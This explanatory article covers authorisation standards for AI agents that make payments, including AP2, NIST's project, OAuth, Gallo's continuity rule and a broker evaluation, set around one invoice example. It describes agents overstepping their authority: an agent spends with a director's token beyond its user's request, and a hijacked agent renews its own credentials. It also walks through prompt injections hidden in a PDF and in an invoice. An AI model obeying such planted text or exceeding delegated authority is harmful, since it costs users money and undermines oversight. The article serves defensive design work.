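Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies. It replaces a general permission to spend money with a mandate, a signed record of what the user authorised. In the version Google announced, a user who is present signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. A user who will be away signs an intent mandate in advance, which sets limits on the agent's purchases. A third record, the payment mandate, shows the payment network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user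 was present.

AP2 was designed for shopping, but its two kinds of approval apply equally well to an invoice. Nadia could sign the exact payment of £1,840 to Holt, and then no agent could change it without invalidating her signature. Or she could sign a limit of £2,000 a month for Holt's invoices and let the agent pay them while she is away. The second option is more useful to a busy firm, but it lets the agent, or anyone who misleads it, choose the payment within the limit.

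NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 concept paper, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asks whether an agent's identity should last only for one task and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that also mentions a planned demonstration. In November, NIST's project page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described the project as a potential one and invited comments. (NIST now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", on that page.)

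| Proposal | How it carries authority | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | A server issues a new token that names user and agent separately | Standard since 2020 |
| Authenticated delegation | The user signs a token linked to both identities | Research proposal |
| IETF guidance for agents | Unique identifiers and short-lived credentials, using existing standards | Working-group draft |
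| Other IETF proposals | Evidence of consent, and narrowing across several agents | Individual drafts |
| MCP authorization | Each token works at one server, which may not forward it | Published specification, deployed unevenly |
| AP2 mandates | The user signs an exact purchase or a set of limits | Industry specification |
| NIST's agent identity project | Guidance and a possible demonstration | Consultation |

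A firm could build most of the invoice example today with token exchange and keys tied to each agent. It would have to work out the rest with its bank, because no finished standard specifies the whole chain.

### Whether a token continues the original request

An agent often holds several tokens at once. Suppose the payment agent also has a standing token from the finance director for any payment up to £50,000. Nadia asks it to pay another supplier and mistypes the amount as £18,400. This exceeds her limit, so no token issued in her name will cover it. The agent uses the director's token, which does. The signature is genuine, the token is current, and the agent is its rightful holder, so the bank makes a payment that the director never asked for and Nadia had no authority to make.

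Gallo uses this kind of case in *Proof-of-Continuity* to argue that holding a token doesn't show that its use continues the request that set the agent to work. Write o for the operation, r for the resource and ℓ for the history of requests that led to the action. If a service checks only whether the agent holds a token for the operation, its decision A ignores the history:

A(o, r, ℓ) = A(o, r, ℓ′)

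The bank must therefore give the same answer whether the payment of £18,400 began with the director or with Nadia. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof about two identical documents has the same structure. Gallo proves that no system can combine checks that ignore history, agents that hold authority from several sources, and complete protection against confused deputies. Forbidding agents to hold any authority of their own would be impractical, so Gallo gives up checks that ignore history.

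Tying each token to the agent's private key doesn't help, because the payment agent is entitled to use both tokens. Gallo's rule limits every later step to the authority in the original request and requires proof that each step follows from the previous one. Nadia's authority doesn't include a payment of £18,400, so the agent can't make one on her behalf at any later step, whatever other tokens it holds.

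The argument is strongest against broad, reusable tokens like the director's and weaker against the third token in the invoice example, which allows only one payment of £1,840 to Holt. Gallo accepts that such details bring part of the history into the decision. AWS's external ID also brings in part of the history.

Gallo doesn't specify how to build the proof that links one step to the next, but suggests that trusted hardware or signed credentials could supply the evidence. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026), matches part of the theory to open-source software and lists what is missing. It also addresses a case that Gallo had left open, in which an agent presents a requested action as its own initiative. Preventing this would require checking every action and establishing what caused it.

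### What the gap analysis measured

Dantuluri and Sundi's paper, dated 31 August 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to compare these mechanisms. They assume an attacker controls everything the model produces, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority delegated to it. They test four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that obtains more permissions than its task needs, and a sub-agent under an attacker's control.

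Dantuluri and Sundi first built a simple agent system that passes one broad token to every sub-agent and leaves decisions to the model. All four attacks succeeded against it. They then examined three popular toolkits for building agents, running LangGraph and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None had built-in limits on delegated authority. None is presented as having them, so the finding is more a warning to developers than evidence of a defect. A separate audit they cite reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other toolkits.

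The paper compares the specifications for MCP and the other standards against eight requirements, such as narrowing authority at each step, revoking it promptly and running checks outside the model. No standard met all eight. The ratings are a matter of judgement and aren't entirely consistent, since the paper gives MCP partial credit for revocation in one comparison and none in another.

Their own solution is a broker, about 160 lines of code that issue a narrower token at each step and check every tool call.

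| Test | Result with the broker |
|---|---|
| The four threats | All blocked |
| Direct attacks on the broker's design | All 11 failed |
| Random or altered tokens | None of 200,000 accepted |
| Actions open to a hijacked sub-agent, out of 8,100 | 1.5 on average |
| Time for each check | About 2.6 millionths of a second |

The timing is the most useful result. A call to a language model takes a large fraction of a second or more, so speed is no reason to leave these checks out. The figure of 1.5 actions is less surprising given that one token in the comparison system opened all 8,100 actions by design, while the broker's tokens opened only the actions in the sub-agent's task. The experiment confirms that the code enforces its limits, but a firm still has to decide what those limits should be for each job.

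Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. They ran the tests without a live model and haven't connected the broker to any of the toolkits. They point out that a stolen token works for an attacker who can also impersonate the agent it belongs to.

Their claim to block confused deputies also needs qualifying. They define a confused deputy as an agent that uses legitimate authority for a purpose nobody intended. The broker stops the agent from going beyond its task, but it can't detect an unintended action within the task. Suppose Nadia's delegation covers Holt's invoices, and an attacker persuades the payment agent to pay a genuine Holt invoice that she is disputing. The payment passes every check.

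### Valid credentials for an action nobody requested

The main objection to relying on signed delegation is that it can show an agent was authorised to act without showing that the user asked for the action. Nik Kale, an engineer who contributes to IETF work on agent identity, gives an example in SC Media's *After the identity fix*. A user asks an agent to summarise a PDF that contains hidden instructions, and the agent changes a customer's email address and triggers a password reset. Nobody asked for either action, yet the credentials are short-lived and limited in scope, and the record of delegation is complete.

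Signed delegation can limit an agent's authority to its task when somebody can state that task precisely in advance. A token for summarising one PDF, for example, wouldn't have allowed a password reset. But many people want an assistant for tasks they can't specify so exactly, such as dealing with the morning's messages, and a token broad enough for that job will also cover actions they don't want.

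Kale proposes attaching a signed record of the request to every tool call. Software outside the model computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the user's words, adds the operation the user asked for, and signs the result. Before acting, the tool compares the signed operation with the one it is about to perform. In the PDF example, the signed operation would be "summarise", so the tool would reject a request to reset a password.

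Naming the operation isn't enough for a payment. If hidden text in Holt's invoice changes the account number, the operation is still "pay" and the record still matches. The approval has to include the details that determine where the money goes, and the bank should pay only if:

(payee, account, amount)ₑₓₑcᵤₜₑd = (payee, account, amount)ₐₚₚᵣₒᵥₑd

An AP2 cart mandate ties approval to the exact details of a purchase. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension lets a token describe a specific action, such as one payment, instead of a general permission.

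The details also need a trustworthy source. If the model copies the account number from the invoice and Nadia approves it without checking, her signature will prevent any later change to the criminal's account number. The software should take the number from the firm's supplier records and warn her if the invoice differs.

Turning a request into precise limits is even harder when the request is vague. Kasselman and colleagues' draft doesn't cover this step. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's words into formal rules, which the user then reviews. Ordinary software enforces the approved rules, so an attacker who later misleads the agent can't change them. But the user has to notice any mistakes in the translation, and is less likely to do so when approving by reflex. NIST's specialists compare that habit to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until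 the victim accepts one. They mention having users approve a plan for a whole task as a way to ask for approval less often.

Kale also proposes dividing important actions into two steps. The agent drafts a payment, and a separate tool confirms that the draft is recent and consistent with the session before sending the money. The tool can also require a person's approval. This is a good safeguard if the separate tool has independent information, such as Nadia's signed request. If it checks only that a recent draft exists, a hijacked agent could write the draft and then ask the tool to send the money.

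### Stopping a payment after the task has begun

Suppose Nadia discovers at 9:06 that the firm has already paid Holt, and cancels the task. The bank can check the third token's signature and expiry without contacting anyone. This makes the check fast, but it also means the bank doesn't know that she has cancelled, so it would accept the token until it expires at 9:07. If the token had lasted until 10:00, the agent could have used it for 54 minutes after she cancelled.

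Kasselman and colleagues therefore present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. A minute's delay between withdrawing an agent's authority and its credential expiring hardly matters if the agent is reading a calendar, but it is long enough to lose the money if the agent is making a payment. Immediately before paying, the bank should also ask the issuer whether the credential is still valid.

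Cancelling the first token must also cancel the two that came from it. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker does this, and in their tests it rejected a token whose parent they had revoked. But a single broker issued every token in those tests. In the invoice example, the firm's server would have to notify the bank's server, and the firm and the bank would need to agree in advance on what cancellation means. Gallo leaves open whether cancellation should block only new steps, invalidate permissions that agents already hold, or stop everything that began with the request.

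Long tasks make short expiry less effective. An agent that works for hours can use a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that it exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the July edition of MCP clarified how clients request refresh tokens, because agents may continue long after the user's last message. A thief who copies one access token still loses access within minutes, but a hijacked agent can keep renewing its own. The authorization server should therefore treat each renewal as a new decision and check whether Nadia still has her job, still has authority to pay suppliers and still needs the task finished. These checks can't reverse a payment the bank has already sent, so Nadia would have to ask Holt to return the £1,840.
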